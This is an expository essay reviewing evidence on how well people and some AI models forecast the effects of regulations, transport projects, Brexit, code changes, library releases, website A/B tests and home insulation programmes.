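Agencies usually count what firms spend on equipment and on running it. Harrington and colleagues say that agencies leave out disrupted production, managers' time and discouraged investment. In some models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of regulation is 30–50% higher than firms' direct spending, but economists have not been able to test such models against real outcomes.

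An auditor has to measure the same things as the original estimate, so an audit normally leaves out any effects that the estimate left out. These audits, like the studies of experiments, therefore hardly measure recall, the share of actual effects that were predicted.

The sulphur dioxide programme had an effect of this kind, which an audit of tons and dollars per ton would have missed. Trading let some plants emit more if others emitted less, and some of the pollution moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants near larger populations in the east. One of the studies in Morgenstern's review estimates that this made health damage in 2002 several billion dollars higher than it would have been without trading.

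Auditors can overlook such effects too. The study of appliance standards found that the regulated appliances were cheaper than expected and mostly no worse in quality. It relied heavily on laboratory tests published in *Consumer Reports*, but owners of front-loading washing machines had complained of mould and won compensation in a nationwide settlement. Morgenstern suggests the study may have missed the trouble and expense of keeping these machines clean.

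### Railways, bridges and roads

Cost estimates for public projects, by contrast, tend to be too low. The best-known evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl compared the estimates used in deciding to build 258 transport projects with their final costs. Nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, with wide variation around each average (Flyvbjerg, *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, 2013).

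Planners also expected too many rail passengers. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) studied 210 projects in 14 countries and found that the average rail forecast was 106% too high. In *Survival of the Unfittest*, Flyvbjerg describes the same shortfall as traffic 51.4% below forecast. The percentages differ because the first is relative to actual traffic and the second to the forecast. A railway with the average cost overrun and the average shortfall would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned.

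Road forecasts were less one-sided than rail forecasts. Half of them were off by more than 20%, with about as many too high as too low. A planner could therefore correct many rail forecasts by lowering them, but this would not make road forecasts more accurate overall.

Officials tend to overestimate the cost of rules but underestimate the cost of railways. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who would complain. Firms protest loudly if a regulator underestimates their costs. An agency and its building contractors both want their project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. Some promoters probably misstate costs on purpose. However, an older study of US federal water projects found a tendency to overestimate costs.

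Overruns can also appear when every estimate is honest. Suppose a city gets rough but unbiased cost estimates for five routes and builds the one with the lowest estimate. That route is more likely than the others to have been underestimated. Auditors see only the route the city built, so on average they will find an overrun, even though the five estimates were right on average.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's evidence

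Flyvbjerg and colleagues included every project for which they could get reliable data, so their sample is not random. They argue that it probably understates overruns, because managers who keep good records and are willing to share them tend to run projects better. This is plausible but hard to test. The sample could also overstate overruns, since notorious failures attract inquiries that produce data.

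Peter Love, an Australian professor of construction, is among the critics who object to both the measurements and the explanation. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes two camps. Flyvbjerg's camp blames optimism and deception, while the other blames changes to the project's scope during planning. Suppose a government approves a four-lane bridge for $100 million and later builds a six-lane bridge for $140 million. Flyvbjerg would record a 40% overrun, but a critic would reply that the government bought a bigger bridge.

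Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that audits should start from the estimate decision-makers had when they approved the project, and should keep extreme cases in the data. They also argued that planners fail to foresee changes in scope because of excessive optimism.

Flyvbjerg's starting point seems better for judging forecasts of what a decision will lead to, because the government in the example ended up spending $140 million. But the overrun alone does not show that the engineers misjudged the cost of a four-lane bridge, let alone that anyone lied.

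Passenger forecasts are the subject of a similar dispute. New railways often take several years to build up their traffic, so first-year counts may understate a forecast's accuracy. But in *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting*, Flyvbjerg cites evidence that lines that open below forecast tend to stay below it.

Road forecasts look more accurate in a later and much larger dataset. *The Changing Accuracy of Traffic Forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts with traffic counts for 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the mean absolute error was 17%. Much of the shortfall came from the years after the 2008 financial crisis. With an adjustment for high unemployment in those years, traffic was about 1% above forecast.

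They also found that newer forecasts were more accurate, whereas Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found no improvement over 30 years. Their sample is about six times as large as Flyvbjerg's and includes more recent projects, so it is the better guide to how accurate road forecasts are today. Because it contains no railways, it does not test Flyvbjerg's most dramatic result.

### Environmental impact statements

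Developers of mines, dams and ports often have to predict the effects on water, air and wildlife before they can build. Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) was the first national audit of such predictions. Buckley could test only predictions that gave a number and for which someone had later monitored the result.

These predictions scored 44% on average, where 100% means a perfect match with the actual impact. Predictions that understated the impact tended to be less accurate, averaging 33%, compared with 53% when the impact was as predicted or milder. These averages exclude vague predictions, such as that an effect would be "minor".

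### Brexit

A national policy is harder to audit than a rule because there is only one country to observe. Before the United Kingdom voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, many economists predicted how leaving would affect its economy. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom et al., 2025) compares these predictions with almost a decade of data. It estimates how the economy would have done without Brexit, partly by comparing the UK with other economies and partly from a survey of British firms.

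By one estimate, Brexit had reduced the UK's output by 6–8% by 2025. Early forecasts of the loss were generally accurate over the first five years but too low over ten. Some forecasts were wrong even in the short run, such as the Treasury's warning that a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession.

The 6–8% estimate is less certain than an experimental result because the pandemic and the rise in energy prices after 2021 affected countries differently, and no statistical method can fully separate their effects from those of Brexit. If the true loss were 4%, the ten-year forecasts would look considerably more accurate.

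## Can developers tell what a code change will touch or break?

Forecasts about software are easier to check than forecasts about national policy, because programming teams keep a dated record of every edit. Researchers can ask developers which parts of a program a change will affect, wait for them to finish the change, and look up which parts they edited. This measures recall, the share of the edited parts that the developers predicted, which audits of regulations and studies of experiments hardly measure.

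### From a request to a list of affected parts

Engineers call this forecasting change impact analysis. *Impact Analysis*, by Jönsson and Lindvall, describes it as a series of lists. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers pay in instalments. The developers first list the parts they will obviously have to edit, such as the checkout page and the payment code. This list is the starting impact set. They then add the parts that depend on those, such as the code for refunds and invoices, to get the estimated impact set. After finishing the work, they list the parts they actually had to change. This actual impact set might include a monthly sales report that nobody had thought of. Developers calculate the precision and recall of the forecast by comparing the estimated set with the actual one.

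Software can help identify what a change may affect by following the links between parts of a program, but in a well-connected program these links soon lead to almost every part. Jönsson and Lindvall give an example with only six parts in which each part ends up affecting all the others. Someone therefore has to judge which links matter for a particular change. Most impact analysis in industry is manual, according to Borg, Alégroth and Runeson (2017), in *Software Engineers’ Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*.

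### Thirty classes predicted, 94 changed

*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) is a four-year study of a project at the Swedish telecom company Ericsson. For each new requirement, the developers predicted which classes (units of code that group data with the operations on it) they would have to change. They made these predictions as part of their normal work, and the project used them to estimate costs and decide which requirements to build.

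Jönsson and Lindvall give the results for all 136 classes in the system:

| | Later changed | Not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 |

Every class the developers named did change, so their precision was 100%. But they named only 30 of the 94 classes that changed, a recall of 32%. They were right about 53% of all classes, and would have been right about 69% if they had predicted that every class would change.

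The perfect precision is less impressive because 69% of the classes changed, and random picks would therefore have been right about 69% of the time. Developers also quite often named a class for one requirement and then changed it because of another, so their precision for individual requirements was lower. The predictions came from project developers, who may have steered some of the work towards the classes they had named.

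The number of classes changed for each requirement was one to seven times the number predicted. Some requirements that looked small turned out to be large, and vice versa, so the project couldn't rely on the predictions to pick out the smallest ones, as it could have if every prediction had been too low by the same factor.

The developers' confidence was a poor guide to how accurate their predictions were. In a companion paper on one of the releases, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (1998), Lindvall and Sandahl report that the developers said they were sure about the number of classes and less sure about the hours of work, but they often predicted too few classes.

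Lindvall (2003) suggests in *Impact analysis in software evolution* that features such as a class's size and its links to other classes could help developers find the affected classes they miss. Jönsson and Lindvall recommend adding a worst-case list of what a change could affect to the usual optimistic one, though developers often find worst-case lists hard to believe because they cover so much of the system.

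All these figures come from one project in the 1990s, so 32% is not a general recall rate for programmers. The AI system that Stengg and colleagues tested on bug fixes in 2026 had a similar recall, 38%, but its precision was only 38%. It had to identify individual pieces of code instead of whole classes, so we cannot tell from the two results whether people or AI systems are better.

### Eleven programmers and no right answer

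Impact assessments often need to be judged before anyone has made the change. There are no edits to compare them with, so the obvious standard is the opinion of other programmers. Tóth (2010), in *A comparison of programmers’ opinions in change impact analysis*, tested how well such opinions agree. Eleven programmers (four computer science students, five PhD students and two professional developers) studied a small folder-synchronising program with 30 classes, which none of them had seen before. Tóth picked seven methods (named pieces of code that each do one job) and asked which other parts of the program any possible change to them would affect.

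The programmers used a tool that showed the links between parts one step at a time. One programmer found 6 dependencies and another found 39. Measured against the longer list, the shorter one would have a recall of at most 15%, and the longer list's precision would be no higher if the shorter one were the answer key. An AI system's score could therefore depend heavily on which list it was marked against.

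Tóth also ran several algorithms on the same seven methods, and their results differed just as widely:

| What the algorithm counts as a dependency | Number found |
|---|---|
| A chain of calls links the two pieces of code | 15 |
| The changed code can influence the other's data or whether it runs | 13 |
| The other code might run after the changed code | 62 |
| At least 40% of past edits to one file came with edits to the other | 37 |
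| Every past edit to one file came with an edit to the other | 4 |

Chains of calls are among the easiest links to see, but the programmers found only 22% of them on average, and one found none. Of the dependencies on a typical programmer's list, 18% matched none of the algorithms' results. Some of these may be mistakes, and others may be real links that a reader can infer from comments or similar code.

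Tóth then pooled all 118 dependencies that any person or algorithm had found and asked the programmers to judge each one. They now accepted 49% of the call dependencies. They recognised many links when shown them that they had missed before. This is evidence that forecasters of experiments have an easier task, because researchers give them the list of outcomes.

The programmers also disagreed with their own earlier answers. The overlap between each person's two lists ranged from 16% to 69% and averaged about 40%. Some of the disagreement arose because the second round used a different tool and counted "I think there is a dependency" as a yes.

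Nobody made the seven changes, so the study measures agreement and cannot show who was right. The question was also unusually open, since "any possible change" to a method covers far more than one particular edit. In *Comparison of Different Impact Analysis Methods and Programmer's Opinion*, Tóth, Hegedűs and colleagues call the idea of an impact set inexact and dependent on context. More precise instructions may help. The evaluators in Stengg and colleagues' study worked from written guidelines and real, finished bug fixes, and their lists overlapped by 51%, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

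### Version numbers as forecasts

Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain, and a change to a library can break the programs that use it. Many maintainers publicly forecast whether a new release will do this by following a convention called semantic versioning. In version 4.2.1, 4 is the major number, 2 the minor number and 1 the patch number. Maintainers raise the major number to warn users that the release may break their programs. When they raise the minor number (for new features) or the patch number (for bug fixes), they are promising that it will not.

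Many programs rely on this promise. By default, programs that use npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, automatically accept new minor and patch releases of their libraries.

*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) checked 119,879 library upgrades in Maven Central, a large public collection of Java packages. Of the releases that maintainers numbered as compatible with the previous version, 20.1% contained a breaking change. The paper also reports that 83.4% of all upgrades complied with semantic versioning, but that figure overstates how well maintainers forecast breakage, because a major release complies whether or not it breaks anything.

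The share of these releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018, so maintainers have become either more careful or better at judging compatibility.

Raemaekers and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in an older study of 22,000 Maven Central packages. They found breaking changes in 30% of releases, according to the summary in *A Machine Learning Approach to Determine the Semantic Versioning Type of npm* (2022). Ochoa and colleagues used a more accurate tool, left out packages that nobody uses as libraries, and had seven more years of data, so their figures are probably more reliable.

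Some breaking changes look harmless. In 2013, the maintainers of a Java library for web servers added one operation to an interface, a list of operations that any class implementing it must provide. They removed nothing and released the change as a minor version. But classes that already implemented the interface now lacked a required operation. One of them was in Spring, a widely used set of Java tools.

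Most breaking changes do no damage, however, because they affect parts of a library that nobody uses. Ochoa and colleagues found that only 7.9% of the programs depending on the libraries they studied were affected. They counted only changes that stop a program from compiling or linking with the library, so their method would miss an operation that still works but returns different results.

In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) tested 384 random npm packages for breaks caused by library updates. For each release, they reconstructed the library versions it would have used at the time and ran the package's own tests. Library updates had broken 11.7% of the packages at some point, and 13.9% of their releases. About 44% of the breaks came from minor releases and another 44% from patches.

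Only 2.6% of the libraries had caused a break. A maintainer who promises compatibility is therefore usually right, but programs depend on many such promises at once. If each update has a 1% chance of breaking a program, 50 independent updates have about a 40% chance of breaking it at least once.

A correct forecast can also become wrong later. In November 2015, the maintainers of one npm package changed the type of object that a function returned, and a package that used the function kept working. Almost three years later, the maintainers of another package fixed a bug by checking types more strictly, and the two changes together broke the package that used the function. To foresee this, the earlier maintainers would have had to predict a change that other people would make in 2018. In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded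 that such indirect dependencies are the largest source of breaks that reach users' programs, and that automatic tools are good at detecting changes in a library's form but cover few of the changes in its behaviour.

Test results are also an imperfect record of what a change broke. Terser, a tool that rewrites JavaScript code, started putting an extra pair of brackets around some functions by default. This broke another package's test, which checked for the exact text without the brackets. The rewritten code may well have worked as before. In other packages, the tests may have missed real faults.

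### Which changes will cause trouble?

Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002), in *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, asked 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company, before they started their next task, whether they knew how to solve it. The researchers urged them to answer yes only if the risk of major unexpected problems was very low. Eighteen of the 54 tasks ran into such problems, which included unexpected effects on other parts of the program.

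| Answer before starting | Tasks | With major unexpected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| Maybe or no | 21 | 8 (38%) |

Maintainers who had doubts ran into problems only slightly more often than confident ones. If we count each answer as a forecast, 31 of the 54 were right. Always predicting "no problems" would have given 36 correct forecasts.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg instead emphasise that a rule predicting trouble for every task of 75 or more lines of code made 19 errors, compared with the maintainers' 23. The rule had unfair advantages, since the researchers fitted it to the same 54 tasks and used the actual number of lines, which nobody knows in advance. It still made one more error than always predicting "no problems", but it identified 10 of the 18 troubled tasks, compared with the maintainers' 8.

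People with more years of experience did not predict problems any better. But those who had helped develop the application had problems in 9 of 36 tasks, compared with 9 of 18 for the others. Knowing the application may help people avoid problems more than predict them, although the groups are too small to be sure.

Experts did poorly against a simple formula in a later study at Ericsson. Tomaszewski, Håkansson and colleagues asked 11 experts to rank the modified components of two large systems by number of faults relative to size (*Statistical models vs. expert estimation for fault prediction in modified code*, 2007). The formula predicted about one fault for every 500 changed lines in a class, then divided by the size of the class. In one system, checking code in the formula's order improved on a random order by three times as much as checking it in the best expert's order.

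Some of the formula's advantage came from ranking individual classes, which the experts found too hard. They ranked only whole components, each made up of several classes. In the other system, the experts did as well as the formula for roughly the first 15% of the code. The study counted all faults equally, and experts may be better at spotting where the serious ones are.

Six of the experts also met to agree on a joint ranking. They agreed on only four of the 35 components, and the resulting ranking was among the worst of all. In DellaVigna and Pope's study of incentives, by contrast, the average of many separate forecasts was better than nearly all the individual ones. But one meeting of six people is little evidence about whether averaging independent forecasts generally works better than discussing them until everyone agrees.

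More elaborate models use the history of each change. In *Studying high impact fix-inducing changes*, Misirli, Shihab and Kamei (2015) tried to predict which changes in six open-source projects would introduce the bugs that took the most work to fix. Their models identified between 56% and 77% of these changes, with an average false alarm rate of 16%. The most useful predictors were the number of lines added, the number of developers involved and how often people had modified the same files before.

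Even a moderate false alarm rate produces many needless warnings when serious bugs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes introduce such a bug, and a model catches 35 of them but also flags 16% of the other 950. It gives 187 warnings, and fewer than one in five are right. A team might still find this useful if checking a change takes minutes and an outage takes up a day.

The labels in this study are uncertain because the researchers had to work out which earlier change had made each fix necessary. In one example, a programmer renamed a variable in the programming language Perl in 2001, and the supposed fix was a 2006 edit by a different programmer that involved 329 lines. The note attached to that edit describes a reorganisation of the code and mentions no bug. If the edit was not a fix, a model that classified the renaming as harmless would have been correct but marked wrong.

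### Effects that no list of files contains

These studies often focus on files and classes because researchers can look them up, but a change affects more than those. Borg and colleagues studied a company that makes safety-critical systems for industrial automation. Its developers must answer 12 questions before they submit a code change. Only one asks which code files or modules they modified. Others ask how the change affects the system's general functions, which tests to run again, and which manuals and help pages need new text.

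The record of edits can also be wrong about which code a change affects. If developers overlook a class they should have changed, the record shows it as unaffected, and a forecast that also missed it counts as correct. A change can affect code that nobody edits, too. When the Linux developers changed a default in 2026, the database PostgreSQL lost nearly half its speed on one server, although its code had not changed. An impact assessment that listed every edited file in Linux would have missed this slowdown.

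The size of a code change is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Jönsson and Lindvall cite a 1983 report that some of the world's most expensive programming errors each came from changing a single digit. A bug that takes four lines to fix could stop every customer from paying. Misirli and colleagues define a high-impact change by the work it causes for developers, but point out that customers would judge it by whether it damages something they depend on.

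Even if developers could list every technical effect of a change, they would not know from that list whether users will be better off. A new checkout page can work exactly as its developers predicted and still lead fewer people to buy, which is why many companies test such changes in experiments.

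## Can product teams tell which changes will help users?

Websites and apps have produced an unusually large record of how changes affect people's behaviour. A company can run an A/B test on millions of users, and each extra test costs little. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook, Google and Microsoft each ran more than 10,000 of these tests a year. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, about 80% of proposed changes went through an A/B test first.

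The predictions in this record are mostly implicit. A team that builds a feature presumably thinks it has a good enough chance of helping users to be worth the work, but we can't tell whether the team put that chance at 20% or 90%.

### Most tested ideas do not help

Across Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas helped, a third showed no clear effect and a third did harm. Dmitriev explains in *A/B Testing at Scale* that Microsoft counts an idea as helpful or harmful only if the difference is statistically significant, so the middle third includes effects too small to detect. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% of tests had positive results.

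*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists published success rates of A/B tests, ranging from 8% for Airbnb's search team to 33% for Microsoft. These figures are rough because companies count successes differently. *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* (Kohavi, 2024) gives the median as 10%. Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, reports a similar rate of about 1 in 8.

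Teams can also badly misjudge which ideas matter most. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and no earlier idea in Bing's history had earned more. Microsoft also spent over $25 million on showing Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, but the feature earned almost nothing. Kohavi and Thomke chose these cases to persuade managers to run more tests, so they do not show how often teams make such large mistakes.

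### Success rates are not prediction rates

Kohavi points out that teams had ranked practically all of these ideas highly enough to build them. Even so, the low success rate does not prove that product teams cannot predict what will work. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas and 10 of them help. An analyst who expected every idea to fail would have been right 90 times, and one who gave each idea a 10% chance would have been perfectly calibrated. A team can also sensibly test an idea with a 10% chance if the test costs $5,000 and a success would earn $1 million.

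*Beyond Opinions About Opinions*, from GoodUI, a website that publishes A/B test results, makes the same distinction between success and prediction. It adds that a product becomes harder to improve as it gets better, which may partly explain why Bing's success rate is lower than Microsoft's overall. The rate also depends on which changes a company tests. Bing doesn't test some low-risk bug fixes, which probably help more often than new features do.

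The harmful third of Microsoft's ideas is better evidence of poor prediction, because a team that knew which ideas would hurt users could have dropped them. But this figure covers only ideas that teams had chosen to test, and the teams may have been good at recognising the worst proposals and rejecting them before that stage.

### Guessing the winner

A more direct way to measure how well people predict is to show them both versions of a page and ask which one won. GoodUI analysed 70,149 such guesses by visitors to GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B tests as puzzles. About 59% were right, with accuracy ranging from 13% on the hardest test to 94% on the easiest. In a course that Kohavi teaches, people could also answer that there was no real difference. About 48% of roughly 700 guesses were right, compared with 33% for random guessing.

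Neither set of tests is a random sample. Kohavi picks tests that teach a lesson, are hard to guess, or had a large effect or, surprisingly, none. Some of the tests may also be well known, so people may remember the results. GoodUI's author discloses that he sells access to A/B test data, which is another possible source of bias.

Random guessing may also be too low a baseline for the 59%. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports that in a consulting agency's catalogue of 337 tests with a declared winner, the new version won 76%. If GuessTheTest's collection is similarly lopsided, its visitors did worse than they would have by always picking the new version.

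Accuracy depends heavily on which tests people are asked to predict. Dooskin cites another of Kohavi's surveys, in which more than 200 practitioners guessed the results of eight tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody got six right, and the average score was 2.3, no better than chance.

Dooskin's own study of human guesses has a fairer baseline, because the old and new versions each won 25 of its 50 tests, so nobody could do well just by favouring new designs. All 50 results were statistically significant. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing guessed the winners and were right 48.5% of the time. Their confident answers were no more accurate, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

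With only 50 tests, this result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 38% to 58%. The even split also removed a clue that practitioners have at work, where they may know that one version usually wins. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and so has an interest in showing that experts do badly. But *LOLA* (2024) reported a similar result for headlines. People saw pairs of headlines from the news site Upworthy that had attracted significantly different numbers of clicks, and they did not do significantly better than chance at picking the catchier one.

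Although Dooskin's practitioners could not identify the winners, they often agreed with one another. Agreement between two practitioners averaged 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the actual results was −0.03. They seem to have shared beliefs about good web design that did not match what users did. Dooskin estimates that the 15 practitioners provided about as much information as two people judging independently, which would explain why the majority vote did not help.

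### Guessing the size

For GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, more than 100 professionals made 1,391 guesses about how much the changes in 13 tests had raised or lowered measures such as sales. They got the direction right about 64% of the time. However, ten of the 13 effects were positive, so always guessing an increase would have been right about 77% of the time.

The median guess missed by 2.7 percentage points, which was larger than most of the actual effects, so guessing zero for every test would probably have given a smaller median error. When a change did harm, the typical guess was 3.5 points too high. Averaging the guesses of five people reduced the typical miss from 2.8 points to 2.3, but adding more people did not reduce it further, and large groups were still too optimistic. People who had seen a similar test missed by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for those who had not.

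People did better in a public contest about the shape of buttons. A marketing journal had published a study in which rounding the corners of a button increased clicks by 55%. In *A/B Testing Throwdown*, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer asked people to predict what rounded buttons would do on two Norwegian shopping sites. Of the 115 predictions, 20 were exactly zero and another 30 were increases of no more than 0.5%. The test, with more than four million users, measured an increase of 0.56%, which was not statistically significant.

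At least 50 of the 115 predictions were therefore within about half a percentage point of the result. The forecasters had some help, because the organisers had told everyone that they suspected the published figure was highly exaggerated. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, by Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer, reports that a later test with 7.4 million users of a Russian wholesaler's website also found no detectable effect.

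Someone who trusted the journal article would have been wrong by a factor of about 100. The original experiment had only 919 visits, and in a test that small, an effect has to look huge to be statistically significant. The problem extends beyond buttons. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests of popular design ideas, which companies ran for the paper with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were much smaller than earlier tests had suggested. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Product teams that learn from published successes are likely to expect too much from their own changes.

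### Predictions by language models

AI companies now offer to predict the results of A/B tests from pictures of the two pages. Dooskin tried this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 330 tests from the agency's catalogue. The model did slightly better than chance overall, but its advantage on the tests with statistically significant results was too small to distinguish from luck.

The agency had also declared winners in many tests that showed no significant difference, and these tests supplied 44% of the labels. The model's predictions matched these doubtful labels more often than the reliable ones. Dooskin suggests this happened because the model had learned the same conventional wisdom about web design as the people who named the winners. If so, some of its apparent skill came from reproducing their opinions.

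Five months later, Squoosh reported a much better result with its own model. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) covers 318 past tests with three possible outcomes: the old version won, the new version won, or the test was inconclusive.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always pick the new version | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 62% |
| Squoosh's UX-1 | 84% |

UX-1's score is far higher than the human averages above, although people have not attempted the same 318 tests. The three general-purpose models were not among the strongest available by November 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also unreliable, giving a consistent answer for only 53% of the tests when the researchers swapped the order of the two pages.

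Researchers at Spotify tried using language models as stand-ins for users, comparing the models' responses to Upworthy headlines with the behaviour of real readers (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*). The raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect measured in real readers. Adjusting them with data from real readers closed the gap, so a company would still need some human results before it could trust the size of an effect measured this way.

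### False wins

A/B tests can give the wrong answer. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are improvements and 900 do nothing. If its tests have 80% power, they detect 80% of real improvements of the size they were designed to find, so they find 80 of the good ideas and miss 20.

Chance differences between the groups will make some of the useless ideas look good. Companies usually accept a 5% risk that an idea with no effect will produce a significant result, and half of those results will look like improvements. So 2.5% of the 900 useless ideas, or 22 or 23, will seem to win. The company will declare about 102 wins, and 22% of them will be false.

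The share of false wins is higher when good ideas are rarer or when tests have less power. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer did this calculation for several companies' published success rates:

| Company | Success rate | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 59% |

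Releasing a false winner usually does little harm to users. Kohavi argues that if the test had 80% power, the change very probably has almost no effect. But the team will expect a gain that never arrives, and may copy the idea elsewhere. Real winners also tend to look better than they are, because teams pick the changes with the highest measured gains. Bing reduced its measured gains by 20% to allow for this. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) recommends choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with the rest.

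Small tests are much less reliable. In 2021, GuessTheTest published a test in which a new page had apparently raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, from 3 of 82 to 12 of 75. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would have required about 42,000 visitors for each version. They put the risk that the win was false at 63%, even if a third of all ideas are good. GuessTheTest has since added a warning that the test was too small.

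The 70,149 guesses came from the same website, so some of those marked wrong may have been right, and vice versa. In the example with 1,000 ideas, someone who knew the true effect of every change would disagree with 22% of the declared wins.

A correct result can still be misleading if the company measures the wrong thing. When Bing shows worse search results, people have to search more often and click on more ads, so revenue rises until users leave for another search engine. Bing's managers therefore decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user. A team that correctly predicted a rise in ad clicks might still have been wrong about whether the change would help users.

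Microsoft checks hundreds to thousands of measures in each test and flags significant changes, which helps it notice unexpected side effects. If teams listed the effects they expected before each test, they could compare their lists with the flagged changes to estimate their recall, the share of actual effects they predicted. Neither the guessing studies nor the studies of policy experiments measure recall.

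## How well do people foresee what a new technology will do once adopted?

Researchers can rarely run anything as clean as an A/B test on a new technology, because it spreads over years, it keeps changing, and early adopters differ from everyone else.

People often fail to distinguish three kinds of forecast about a new technology. With an AI coding tool, for example, they may predict when it will be able to fix a certain kind of bug, what it will cost and how many companies will buy it, or how much time it will save the programmers who use it. Only the last is a forecast of an effect. Researchers can score the first two by looking up a date, a price or a sales figure, but to score the last they need to estimate what would have happened without the technology.

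### Projected and measured energy savings

Home insulation provides some of the best evidence on how well people foresee a technology's effects, because engineers project each house's energy savings before the work starts, and meters record its energy use afterwards.

The US Weatherization Assistance Program pays to insulate the homes of low-income families, seal draughts and replace old furnaces. An auditor inspects each house and enters its details into a computer model, which estimates how much each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements that are projected to save at least as much as they cost.

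Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested these projections in Michigan. They took 34,161 households that seemed eligible and randomly chose about a quarter to receive visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork. They randomized this encouragement because they could not refuse anyone a federal benefit, and because comparing participants with other households could have been misleading, since families who complete the long application may differ in how much energy they need. About 6% of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with about 1% of the others.

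The two groups should otherwise have used the same amount of energy, apart from chance, so any difference comes from the extra 5% of homes that had the work done. If the encouraged group used 1% less energy overall, for example, those homes would have saved 1% divided by 5%, or 20%.

Fowlie and colleagues found an energy saving of about 20%, or 17 million British thermal units (MMBtu) a year. This was only 30% of the 56 MMBtu the engineers had projected. Over the life of the improvements, the savings were worth about half of what the work cost.

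The projected percentages were less wrong than the projected amounts. On average, the model predicted a 46% cut in gas use and a 15% cut in electricity use, so the measured percentage cut in total energy was roughly half the projected one. This suggests the model also overestimated how much energy the homes had used before the work.

The 30% figure is uncertain, and it describes only households that took part because of the encouragement. When Fowlie and colleagues compared applicants who received the work with applicants who did not, the saving was only 8–10%, which would make the projections look even worse. The estimated gap also grew, from projections about 2.5 times the actual savings in the 2015 version of *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* to more than three times in the 2018 version.

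The researchers were also surprised by how few people applied at first, even though they were offering help to get free home improvements worth about $5,000. They had to raise more money for the campaign, which ended up costing more than $1,000 for each home that had the work done.

Projections for other programmes were also too high, but by very different amounts. The table combines the Michigan result with figures from *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) and from slides by the National Socio-Environmental Synthesis Center (2016).

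| Programme | Share of projected savings achieved |
|---|---|
| Low-income homes, Michigan | 30% |
| Low-income homes, Illinois | 51% |
| Home improvements, Wisconsin | 58% |
| Insulation and draught sealing, Massachusetts | 73% |
| Low-income homes, an earlier study by Graff Zivin and Novan | 80% |
| New refrigerators | 30% |
| New room air conditioners | 0% |

These shares are only approximate. Fowlie and colleagues cite the same Wisconsin study for a much lower figure, 29%, which covers natural gas only.

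### Why the houses saved less

Economists have often suspected the rebound effect. Once heating becomes cheaper, people may spend some of the savings on keeping their homes warmer. If so, the engineers would have correctly predicted how the building would perform but not how its occupants would respond.

To check, Fowlie and colleagues sent surveyors with thermometers to Michigan homes on cold days. Homes that had received the work were 0.65°F warmer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The surveyors tried to contact 6,400 households and measured the temperature in only 688, so the people who let them in may not have been typical. But a rebound large enough to explain a 70% shortfall would probably have shown up.

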